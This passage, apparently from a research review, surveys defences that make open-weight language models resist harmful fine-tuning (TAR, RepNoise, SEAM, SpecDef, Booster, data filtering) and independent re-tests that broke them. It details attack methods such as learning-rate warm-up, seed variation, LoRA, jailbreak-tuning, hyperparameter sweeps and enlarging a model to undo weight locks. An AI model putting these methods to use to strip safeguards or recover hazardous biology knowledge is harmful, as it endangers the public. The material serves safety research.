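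Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking for attacks that leave the weights alone. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cut the average success rate over ten test conditions, nearly all of them attacks, from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss in conversational ability. But in a refusal test by Tamirisa and colleagues, the same model with circuit breakers complied with 84.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, more than the ordinary model did. Strong results against harmful prompts therefore did not predict how well the defence would resist fine-tuning. It may have failed because circuit breaking is itself a small low-rank change to the weights, which another small change can cancel.

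### Making harmful training destroy the model

Henderson and colleagues designed self-destructing models to give an attacker no advantage over starting with an untrained model. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method that links harmful and useful training so that an attacker who makes the model more harmful also makes it less capable.

It works through the directions of two gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on useful ones. An attacker's step changes the weights by $-\eta g_a$, so to a first approximation it changes the useful loss by

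$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, g_a\cdot g_b = -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a,g_b).$$

If the cosine is negative, the useful loss goes up. With both gradients of length 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a cosine of $-0.5$, each step adds about 0.05 to it. SEAM therefore includes the cosine in its loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}, \qquad L_{\text{sd}} = \cos\big(g_a(\theta), g_b(\theta)\big).$$

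$L_{\text{ul}}$ is the negative of the loss on harmful answers. Minimising it moves the model further from the attacker's goal, so the attack needs more steps and damages the model more. $L_{\text{up}}$ is the loss on refusals of the same harmful requests. This term stabilises the model, which scored close to random guessing without it. Minimising $L_{\text{sd}}$ directly would require computing second derivatives for a model with billions of weights, so SEAM estimates them from how the gradients change after a tiny shift in the weights.

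The standard attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on 1,000 BeaverTails examples for 250 steps, at learning rates from 0.00002 to 0.0002. At the highest rate, the SEAM-trained model's average accuracy on four general tests dropped from about 51% to below 30%, close to chance on some of them. Before any attack, SEAM had lowered accuracy on the same tests by less than one point, and the model could still learn most harmless tasks about as well as the original. Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its general accuracy stayed above 30%, and no attack in their main series met both conditions.

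Another of their experiments did produce a break by this standard. They trained the defence on seven of the BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, the model reached 11.7% harmfulness with its general accuracy at 49.7%. The undefended model reached 27.1% harmfulness, so SEAM still helped. The defence also did little to degrade the model when the attacker mixed harmful examples into harmless ones. With one harmful example in five, the model kept its full ability and scored 9.5% for harmfulness, just under the limit.

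These results suggest that a careful attacker would look for changes to the weights that improve both harmful and useful performance. Such changes exist unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Wang and colleagues found that several attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities failed, but they left stronger versions to future work. If the model does collapse, the attacker loses only that copy.

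The table lists the main reported results. Their scales for harm differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The SEAM results are from the test on unseen categories.

| Method and model | Attacks | Harm score before attack | After attack, defended | After attack, undefended | General ability before any attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26, mostly of 500 steps | 28.1% on WMDP-Bio | 35.2% on average | 70.5% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
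| RepNoise, Llama-2-7b-chat | 6, on 1,000 or 10,000 examples | 0.05 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.47–0.74 | 46% → 45% |
| SEAM, Llama-2-7b | 5, at different learning rates | 3.8% | 0–11.7% | 27.1–79.6% | 51.6% → 50.9% |

### Four conditions for an "immunized" model

Inventors who choose their own attacks and scales can make very different defences look successful. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, proposed a common standard. They assume an attacker who has the weights and enough harmful data but can't afford to train a comparable model from scratch. A model is immunized against that attacker if it meets these conditions:

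1. Resistance. The defender chooses a harmfulness limit $\phi$. Under strong resistance, the model stays below it however long the attacker trains. Under weak resistance the model may eventually cross the limit, but only after more steps than the attacker can afford.
2. Stability. On harmless tasks, the model performs about as well as it did before the defence.
3. Generalization. The defence works against harmful examples that the defender never saw, either from the same domain or, more ambitiously, from a different one.
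4. Trainability. Users can fine-tune the model on harmless data in about the same number of steps as before.

Nobody has demonstrated strong resistance for a language model. The original papers on these methods report evidence only of weak resistance, measured by how many steps or examples an attacker needs to undo the defense. TAR clearly fails on stability. RepNoise and SEAM do much better on both stability and trainability, but RepNoise falls short on generalization, which is probably the most important condition in practice because a defender will rarely have the attacker's data.

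The fourth condition is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. Rosati and colleagues include it partly because many people with no bad intentions will want to remove a defence that blocks ordinary training, and one of them may well publish the method.

They also recommend testing learning rates that range from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, and designing attacks with full knowledge of the defence. The main RepNoise test, run by many of the same researchers, covered three learning rates.

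### Why training can be slow: a worked example

Weak resistance is about speed, and mathematicians have long studied what makes gradient descent slow. Suppose that a model has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and that the attacker's loss is

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12\left(a x^2 + b y^2\right), \qquad a > b > 0.$$

The attacker wants to reach the minimum of the loss, where both weights, $x$ and $y$, are zero. The loss has a large curvature $a$ along $x$ and a small curvature $b$ along $y$. One gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta a$ and $y$ by $1-\eta b$.

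The steep direction limits the learning rate. If $\eta$ is greater than $2/a$, then $x$ overshoots by more each time and the training diverges. At $\eta = 3/a$, for example, $x$ doubles in size at every step. A safe choice is $\eta = 1/a$, which takes $x$ to zero immediately but shrinks $y$ by only a factor of $1-b/a$ per step. To make $y$ a hundred times smaller, the attacker needs

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-b/a)}$$

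steps. That is about 44 if $a/b = 10$ and about 4,600 if $a/b = 1{,}000$. The ratio $a/b$ is called the condition number, and a defender who increases it a hundredfold has made the attack about a hundred times longer.

If the attacker rescales the second weight to $z = y\sqrt{b/a}$, the loss becomes $\tfrac12 a(x^2+z^2)$ and the two curvatures are equal. The attacker then reaches the minimum in one step of size $1/a$ instead of 4,600 steps, although the model and the target are the same.

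A large number of training steps therefore doesn't prove that the model has a lot to learn. A defender can create the delay without removing any knowledge, and someone who finds the right change of units can eliminate it without teaching the model anything. Two models could both withstand 4,000 steps of the same attack, one because it lacks the knowledge and the other because of an awkward choice of units.

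The example is much simpler than a real model. In a language model, the curvature changes during training, and the steep and gentle directions are mixtures of billions of weights, so the right rescaling is far harder to find. Rescaling also can't give a model facts it never learned. But attackers don't have to use plain gradient descent. Common training programs already adjust the step size for each weight separately, which can remove some of the delay, and an attacker may be satisfied well before reaching the bottom. The example also doesn't show that TAR, RepNoise or SEAM work by changing the curvature.

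In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) defined immunization using the condition number. The defence should make it much larger for harmful training but not for useful training. They showed that, for linear models in which the attacker trains only a final layer on top of features the defender supplies, whether this is possible depends on how similar the harmful and useful data are. If both vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no choice of features can make one task hard to learn and the other easy. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, but it gives some reason to expect immunization to be difficult in a field like virology, where harmful and useful knowledge overlap so much.

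### Locking a model against all training

Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues gave up on distinguishing harmful training from useful training, and blocked both. Their 2025 workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presents a global lock that makes training on any task too slow and unstable to succeed. They compare it to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music, and discuss the laws against circumventing such locks. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full theory.

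A model with two weights and the output $w_2 w_1 x$ illustrates the trick. Suppose both weights are 1. If the defender changes $w_1$ to 10,000 and $w_2$ to 0.0001, the output stays the same for every input. But with the usual squared-error loss, the curvature in the direction of $w_2$ is $(w_1x)^2$, which is now a hundred million times larger. An attacker has to reduce the learning rate accordingly, and then $w_1$ barely changes.

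In a large model the weights of a layer form a table, and the table's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions. The method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor $\alpha$ and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. The central theorem connects this to curvature. If $H$ is the table of all the second derivatives of the loss and $\sigma_1$ denotes the largest singular value, then for a suitable weight table $W$

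$$\sigma_1(H) \;\ge\; \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2.$$

The tables $A$ and $C$ depend on the rest of the model and the data, and the cosines measure how closely the three tables align. If $A$, $C$ and the cosines are held fixed, a larger $\sigma_1(W)$ guarantees a larger maximum curvature. The guarantee is weak if a cosine is close to zero, and the defender may then have to alter more layers.

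Greater curvature forces plain gradient descent to take smaller steps. It affects faster methods less strongly. For the best method that uses only gradients, the number of steps needed to guarantee convergence grows with the square root of the curvature, so a hundredfold increase in curvature multiplies that number by ten. When $\alpha$ is large enough, training is stable only at learning rates so low that the updates have no numerical effect. These limits apply to an attacker who trains the published file without altering it first.

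The experiments support the theory for that attacker. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought the model back above 60% on WMDP-Bio within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ set to 10,000, every run diverged almost immediately at all five learning rates. Three training algorithms designed to handle difficult curvature also failed once $\alpha$ was high enough. Before any attack, SpecDef changed the model's scores on general tests by at most one point.

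A developer who sets $\alpha$ too low could publish a model that is easier to attack than the original. In a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the unlocked model took 580 steps to reach the attacker's target at one learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the attacks took about 16 steps and ended with an average score above the target, though at least one of the runs damaged the model. The attacks were probably faster because a moderate increase in curvature also makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training unless it makes training fail.

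None of the ten earlier defences in the comparison withstood fine-tuning at every learning rate the team tried. RepNoise, an earlier defence whose development Rosati also led, lasted no more than about 40 steps at four of the five rates.

### What an informed attacker can undo

Rosati and colleagues then prove that their own approach can't provide security. Under standard assumptions about the data and the model's components, changing the weight tables is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while leaving the outputs the same. But whatever a defender does to the tables in this way, an attacker who understands it can reverse by rewriting the model in a larger form. If the defender has raised the largest singular value to $M$, a model about $k$ times the size brings it down to

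$$M^{1/k}.$$

With $M$ at one million, tripling the size reduces it to 100. The size the attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

The team carried out the attack on a model of 360 million weights with every layer locked. At $\alpha = 100{,}000$, undoing the lock required a model about four times the size of the locked one. Making the lock a hundred times stronger, at $\alpha = 10$ million, raised this to about ten times. Undoing the stronger lock raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a good gaming computer can handle. The same increase would be an obstacle for a large model, since a model of eight billion weights would grow to about 80 billion, too many for most home equipment. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this would not stop a state weapons programme.

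They separate a "safety regime", with no adversary, from a "security regime", with a motivated attacker, and recommend convergence control only for the first. This is close to the distinction between casual modification and a determined adversary. A lock could protect a safeguard against casual modification, but only by preventing ordinary fine-tuning as well, so the company that wanted to build a study aid could not build it from that model.

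Some developers may accept that trade-off. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple justify their work on locks by arguing that worries about unauthorised changes can sometimes outweigh the benefits of letting users fine-tune. Developers who still want users to be able to fine-tune would need a lock that distinguishes between kinds of training, which Rosati and colleagues leave to future work.

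The proof covers only defences that work by slowing down training. It does not cover models that lack the dangerous knowledge, attackers who need no training, or attackers who copy the model's abilities into another model. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future research look for defences that don't depend on slowing down training, such as encryption or hardware that runs only approved models.

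### Steep valleys and flat ground

The theory also has a gap on the defender's side, because a high condition number is necessary for slow training but not sufficient. Under the standard formula, the squared distance to the target after $t$ steps is at most $(1-b/a)^t$ times its starting value. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that this is only an upper limit, so the actual distance can fall fast even when the limit falls slowly. In the two-weight example, an attacker who happens to start with $y$ at zero finishes in one step, even if $a/b$ is a million.

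The analysis behind the BECON training method assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent. It concludes that a resistant model needs a high condition number and also small gradients of the harmful loss, so that a step in any direction changes that loss little. BECON raises the condition number using an estimate of the curvature that takes little compute, and keeps the gradients small by penalising any drop in the harmful loss after one simulated attack step. In a test where a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, raising the condition number alone cut the harmful share of answers from 23.9% to 20.1%. The penalty alone cut it to 10.4%, and the two together cut it to 3.7%.

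Rosati and colleagues had warned that a flat loss landscape is a poor defence by itself, because the attacker can take bigger steps. BECON's high curvature is supposed to make bigger steps dangerous, but the results for open weights suggest that the warning still applies. When Nguyen, Le and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on purely harmful data, the share of harmful answers was 1.0% at a learning rate of 0.00001, 34.3% at five times that rate and 54.8% at fifty times.

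BECON did better against a small relearning attack. After unlearning and then retraining on 60 examples, a model with BECON scored about 36% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 63% for one without it. But 60 examples is very few, and longer attacks on the refusals weakened the defence. The share of harmful responses rose from 1.0% after five epochs to 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. At that point, TAR was at 54.9% and RepNoise at 55.8%, only two or three points worse than BECON, the newest of the three defences. Nguyen, Le and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and they suspect that current defences for open weights share this limit.

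## Independent re-tests of the claims

The defended RepNoise and TAR models were both published, so other researchers could try to break them. Qi and colleagues did so in 2024, starting with the original weights, code, data and settings. They stayed largely within the kinds of attack that the defenses were claimed to resist.

### The same attack, five times

The RepNoise code presented the training examples in the same order each time and always chose the model's most probable next word, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with the unchanged code. They then ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples differently with each seed. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7b-chat after the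 same attack.

TAR failed in the same way. The team repeated three attacks from the original paper, each with 1,000 steps of training on biology texts. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks left the WMDP-Bio score at about 25%, which is chance, and that the third raised it to about 45%. Those figures again fell within the range of the team's five runs of each attack, but the best run of each raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

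Zhang's MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports the same inconsistency with both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The same attack on TAR succeeded in some runs and failed in others, depending on the random initialisation. TAR still made the model harder to tamper with than one with no safeguard.

A defence that fails at random is much weaker than a single test suggests. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who makes $n$ attempts succeeds at least once with probability

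$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that one run of the attack breaks the defence is 0.2. A tester who runs the attack once will probably see the defence hold, but an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of breaking it. The attacker needs five runs on average, so the defence multiplies the computing needed by five.

### Small changes to the attack

Both teams had written their own training programs for the attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated the tests with a widely used standard trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the model, data and main settings the same. Attacks on both RepNoise and TAR then succeeded more consistently, and the model defended with RepNoise ended up as harmful as the undefended one. The programs differ in several small ways, such as which words count towards the loss, so this comparison doesn't show exactly what made the attacks stronger. An attacker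 would probably use the standard trainer anyway.

The team also investigated why some runs against TAR failed. The gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, which probably changed the weights far too much and damaged the model. A standard remedy is warm-up, which means starting training at a very low learning rate and raising it gradually. One of the original attacks already had a short warm-up and succeeded only some of the time. With a longer warm-up, and a gradual decrease in the learning rate afterwards, the loss fell smoothly and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR's effectiveness depends on the early instability. If they are right, TAR works rather like the awkward choice of units in the two-weight example, which delayed training without removing any knowledge.

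Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported in the original TAR paper that LoRA largely broke the safeguard, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it. But LoRA accounted for only 2 of the 28 biology attacks in the paper's first version, so the most effective method had a weight of about 7% in the headline average. Twenty of the 28 attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single collection of biology texts.

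The final version of the paper by Tamirisa and colleagues gives a separate score for each of its 26 biology attacks, averaged over three seeds. Eighteen attacks left the model at 30% or below on WMDP-Bio, four raised it to between 43% and 53%, and the other four to between 60% and 68%. The undefended model scored 70.5%, so the strongest attack recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, although the average score across all 26 attacks was only 35.2%.

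A low WMDP-Bio score can also depend on how the tester presents the questions. Testers usually give the model a bare question and check which of the letters A to D it makes most probable as the next token. The first published TAR model scored at chance on that test. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format, without any fine-tuning. The model now tended to answer in sentences, so GPT-4o and human readers identified the letter it had chosen, and its accuracy was more than 45%. The model had evidently kept more of the knowledge than the usual test indicated.

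Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to their training data. The texts meant to preserve the model's harmless abilities contained a lot of the biology that TAR was supposed to suppress. The researchers removed this material and trained a second model, and the chat format did not raise that model's score.

### Damage to the rest of the model

The corrected model was much worse at ordinary biology and often answered simple questions with nonsense. To measure how garbled each model's answers were, Qi and colleagues computed their perplexity using GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so garbled text usually gets a high value. The average was 3.8 for the original Llama model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one.

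The damage also went well beyond biology. The table gives percentages before any attack.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
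| HEx-PHI (harmful requests answered) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Scores on MMLU, the main test of general ability in the TAR paper, fell by about 11 points, a loss a developer might accept in exchange for the safeguard. GSM8K scores fell from 74.4% to under 5%. MMLU questions require only a letter as an answer, while GSM8K problems usually take several lines of working, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense when they had to produce text.

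The last two rows of the table are arguably worse for a safety method. On both tests, TAR made the model as released more willing to answer harmful requests on other subjects. This may be because the extra training eroded Llama's original refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

Qi and colleagues also found evidence that neither defence had removed the information it targeted. After they fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. They fine-tuned the corrected TAR model only on texts that TAR was meant to leave unaffected, and its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. Those texts shouldn't have taught it the missing biology, so most of that knowledge was presumably still in the weights.

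Researchers had written or selected the 100 examples in earlier work on how harmless-looking data can break safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary fine-tuning job would undo RepNoise. Tamirisa and colleagues tried a more ordinary job on TAR. They fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts, which raised its accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% but its WMDP-Bio score only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They used different texts from Qi and colleagues and a tenth of the learning rate, so both results can be true. A company that wanted to keep the safeguard would have to know which data and settings were safe.

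### The defenders' reply

In the final version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the results vary with the order of the examples. They had missed this because the software that divides the data among several chips used a default seed instead of the ones they set. As a result, the test attacks presented their examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during TAR's training. After they corrected the error, the results at 1,000 steps varied from seed to seed, but the attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five of their repeats.

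Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claim in the final version of their paper. In the first version, they assumed an attacker who would fine-tune for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000. The final version gives 500 steps as its example of a reasonable limit. Qi and colleagues' attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so they don't directly contradict the new claim. But the final paper's results count against it as a claim about the worst case, because the paper's attacks ran for 500 steps by default and four of them still raised the WMDP-Bio score to 60% or more.

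The team also argues that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, though they have to do so before release. An earlier version of TAR did badly against attackers who fine-tuned first on harmless texts and then on biology. It did clearly better after the team added a short version of that attack to the simulated ones. The average score after two such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

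Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get round any such defence. They present it as a way to raise attackers' initial costs, alongside wider efforts to make AI help defenders more than attackers. But at about 30,000 tokens a step, 500 steps of fine-tuning on an eight-billion-parameter model take only about half an hour on one H100, so most of the added cost would come from failed runs and working out why they failed.

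### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Qi and colleagues examined only two defences, chosen because their inventors had stated clearly what would count as failure. Their five repeats can show that an attack works, but they are too few to estimate how often it does. Hossain and colleagues tested much more widely with TamperBench, a public toolkit that runs the same attacks and measurements on every model. They began with 21 open-weight models of up to about eight billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The other five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released by the inventors of TAR, circuit breaking and other defences.

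Each model faced nine attacks:

- Full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples.
- Full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text from books.
- Fine-tuning on harmful examples translated into French.
- Three forms of jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful examples also contain a set phrase or framing that encourages the model to comply.
- An attack that leaves the weights alone and adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model.

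For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, the team ran a hyperparameter sweep of 40 trials per model, for a total of more than 6,700 trials. In each trial, a search program chose the learning rate, number of steps and a few other settings, trained the model, scored the result and used the score to choose the next settings. From each sweep, the team kept the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro.

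All 21 models scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after the attack that was most effective on each. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as strong, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84.

An attacker with one H100 could run all 40 trials of a search like this on an eight-billion-weight model in less than two days, not counting the time needed to score them. This estimate assumes six operations per weight per token, with every trial as long as the sweep allowed and every example filling the maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Each trial would then take a little over an hour. Stronger attacks than those the sweeps found are also possible. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful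 examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best LoRA scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

Larger models were no safer. In a smaller set of tests, with 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. These tests covered only two large models and no defended ones.

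### Why an attack must leave the model useful

If testers don't limit how much general ability a model can lose, they may count a broken model as a dangerous one. When testers searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without this limit, full fine-tuning lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Guessing would score about 10%, since the questions have up to ten options.

Low ability can also look like resistance. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT, while Qwen3-8B-Base, which has over ten times as many weights, averaged 0.84. The smaller model refused only slightly more often (12% compared with 10%), but its answers were less specific and less convincing. The 10% rule can't correct for this because it compares each model only with itself before the attack.

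The same problem makes TAR's result hard to interpret. TAR had the best worst-case score of the defended models, 0.12 below the undefended Llama's 0.88. After malicious attacks it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so some of the resistance seems genuine. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of the drop came from a failure to follow instructions, since 22% of TAR's responses didn't give a letter as the answer. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model judge the content instead, the score rose only to 24%.

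TAR scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, so the 10% limit on lost performance was only 1.8 points, and an attack that lowered the score by two points did not count. With the 560 questions used, a score at that level has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so some effective attacks on TAR may have been excluded by chance. The results also depend on the grader. With a cheaper grading model, TAR averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, which makes TAR look considerably better than the worst-case scores do.

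### How the other defences did

None of the other four released defences gave much protection against malicious attacks. CRL trains the model to give harmful prompts similar internal representations so that it can't produce detailed answers to them. Its worst case was 0.87, compared with 0.88 without a defence. It did somewhat better after fine-tuning on harmless text, with an average of 0.26, compared with 0.35 without a defence.

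The results for harmless text confirm that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards with almost no loss of ability, but they don't measure how often this happens. The team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that did the most damage. A company making a study aid would instead choose settings that worked well for that product, so the scores are closer to a worst case for a developer than to an average.

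Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and code and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, producing another 21 defended models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

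Some of these comparisons put the defences at a disadvantage. CRL was designed to resist attacks through prompts and internal activations, not fine-tuning. T-Vaccine's developers measured the model's usefulness only after further training, so they may never have meant it to do well before then. The team checked each rebuilt defence against at least one attack and got most of the defences to work under mild conditions. RSN-Tune showed no benefit in either the rebuilt version or its developers' own code.

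In these experiments, TamperBench also tests only whether refusals survive, so it can't show how well TAR achieves its main purpose of keeping knowledge of weapons-related biology out of reach. The evidence on that still comes from Qi and colleagues, Zhang, and TAR's inventors.

### A weaker attack

Many defenses were designed to resist only mild attacks, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a weakened one. It allowed at most 64 training steps, and only 2% of the examples were harmful. At the benchmark's usual batch size of 16, that is at most 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful. A company might do something similar by accident if it fine-tuned a model on customer messages that included a few abusive ones.

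One of the defences they tested this way was Booster. It trains the model on

$$L(\theta) = f(\theta) + \lambda\,\big[h(\theta) - h(\theta')\big],$$

where $f$ is the loss on ordinary safety training, $h$ is the loss on harmful examples and $\theta'$ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning. The part in brackets is how much an attacker would gain from that step. Training makes it small, so the first steps of a real attack should achieve little. The other defence was a simplified TAR whose simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64, so its results don't say much about TAR itself.

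The test had three stages. The team first searched for the most harmful version of the weakened attack on each undefended model. They then tuned the defence's settings to do as well as possible against that attack. Finally, they searched again for the best settings for both the weakened and the full LoRA attack against the tuned model. The last stage matters because a defence tuned to stop one set of attack settings might fail against slightly different ones.

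| Defence and model | Weakened attack: change in StrongREJECT score with the tuned defence | Full attack: score with the tuned defence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 → 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| Simplified TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 → 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

On Qwen3-8B, Booster almost eliminated the harm from the weakened attack. This is probably the best evidence so far that a defence of this kind can protect against casual modification, and it comes from independent researchers, who tuned the defence and then attacked it again. The model would probably keep most of its safeguards if a company fine-tuned it on data containing a few bad examples, or if someone made a single weak attempt to remove them.

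Booster was much less useful on Llama-3-8B, where a score of 0.41 still means a good deal of harmful compliance. Nobody has explained the difference, so a developer couldn't assume that the Qwen result would carry over to a new model. Booster also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with its default settings and by 8 after tuning. Even 8 points is a large loss for every user of a model that starts at about 45%.

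Both defences failed against the full attack on all three models, whether tuned or not. The attack uses only 1,350 harmful examples from an existing research collection, at most 1,024 steps and a program that searches for good settings. By this measure, a determined adversary needs neither special expertise nor much money. Booster stops people who have about 20 harmful examples mixed into their data, most of whom aren't seriously attempting an attack, but not someone who downloads a purely harmful set and keeps trying.

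### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between developers' claims and outside tests across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. As far as Casper and colleagues know, the best defence that outsiders have tested withstands only several hundred steps. Most safety training and unlearning fails within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to considerably reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

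The size of the gap is uncertain because the claim is measured in examples and the finding in steps. An attack of 300 steps with 32 examples per batch processes 9,600 examples, so "thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" could describe the same defence. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison using steps for both, which makes the inventors' claim look further from the finding than the original wording does.

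## Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data

The defences in the re-tests all started from a model that had already learned the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that this was why the defences broke so easily. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which more fine-tuning can remove. They therefore tried to stop the model from learning the subject in the first place.

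Suppose a subject consists of 1,000 unconnected facts, and an attacker has training examples for 20 of them. If a safeguard has only suppressed the facts, the 20 examples may bring back nearly all 1,000, because the same small change to the weights lets the model use any of them. Something like this happened with TAR when Qi and colleagues trained the protected model on texts that shouldn't have taught it the forbidden biology. If the model never learned the facts, the 20 examples teach it only those 20, and the attacker has to find material on the other 980. Filtering probably hinders recovery less than this example suggests, because facts in real subjects are connected, and a model that knows ordinary biology can guess some of what is missing and learn the rest faster.

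### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with the same design but different data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in a final stage with a higher share of scientific and instructional material.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents separated the remaining documents into those about biological threats and those about ordinary biology. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, less than 1% of the compute used for training.

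The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The classifier therefore cleared almost half of what the blocklist had flagged, so the strict filter probably discarded a lot of harmless science. The team saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities, but they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

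The team had to modify WMDP-Bio before using it to test whether the models lacked the knowledge it covers, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that hides the options and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking lowered scores further.

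The filtered models resisted tampering for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the alternatives. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, both alone and combined with training against disturbed activations. They left out TAR because it took a lot of compute and was hard to run reliably. They ran the attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, each time making two passes through the 24,453 documents, or 305 million tokens.

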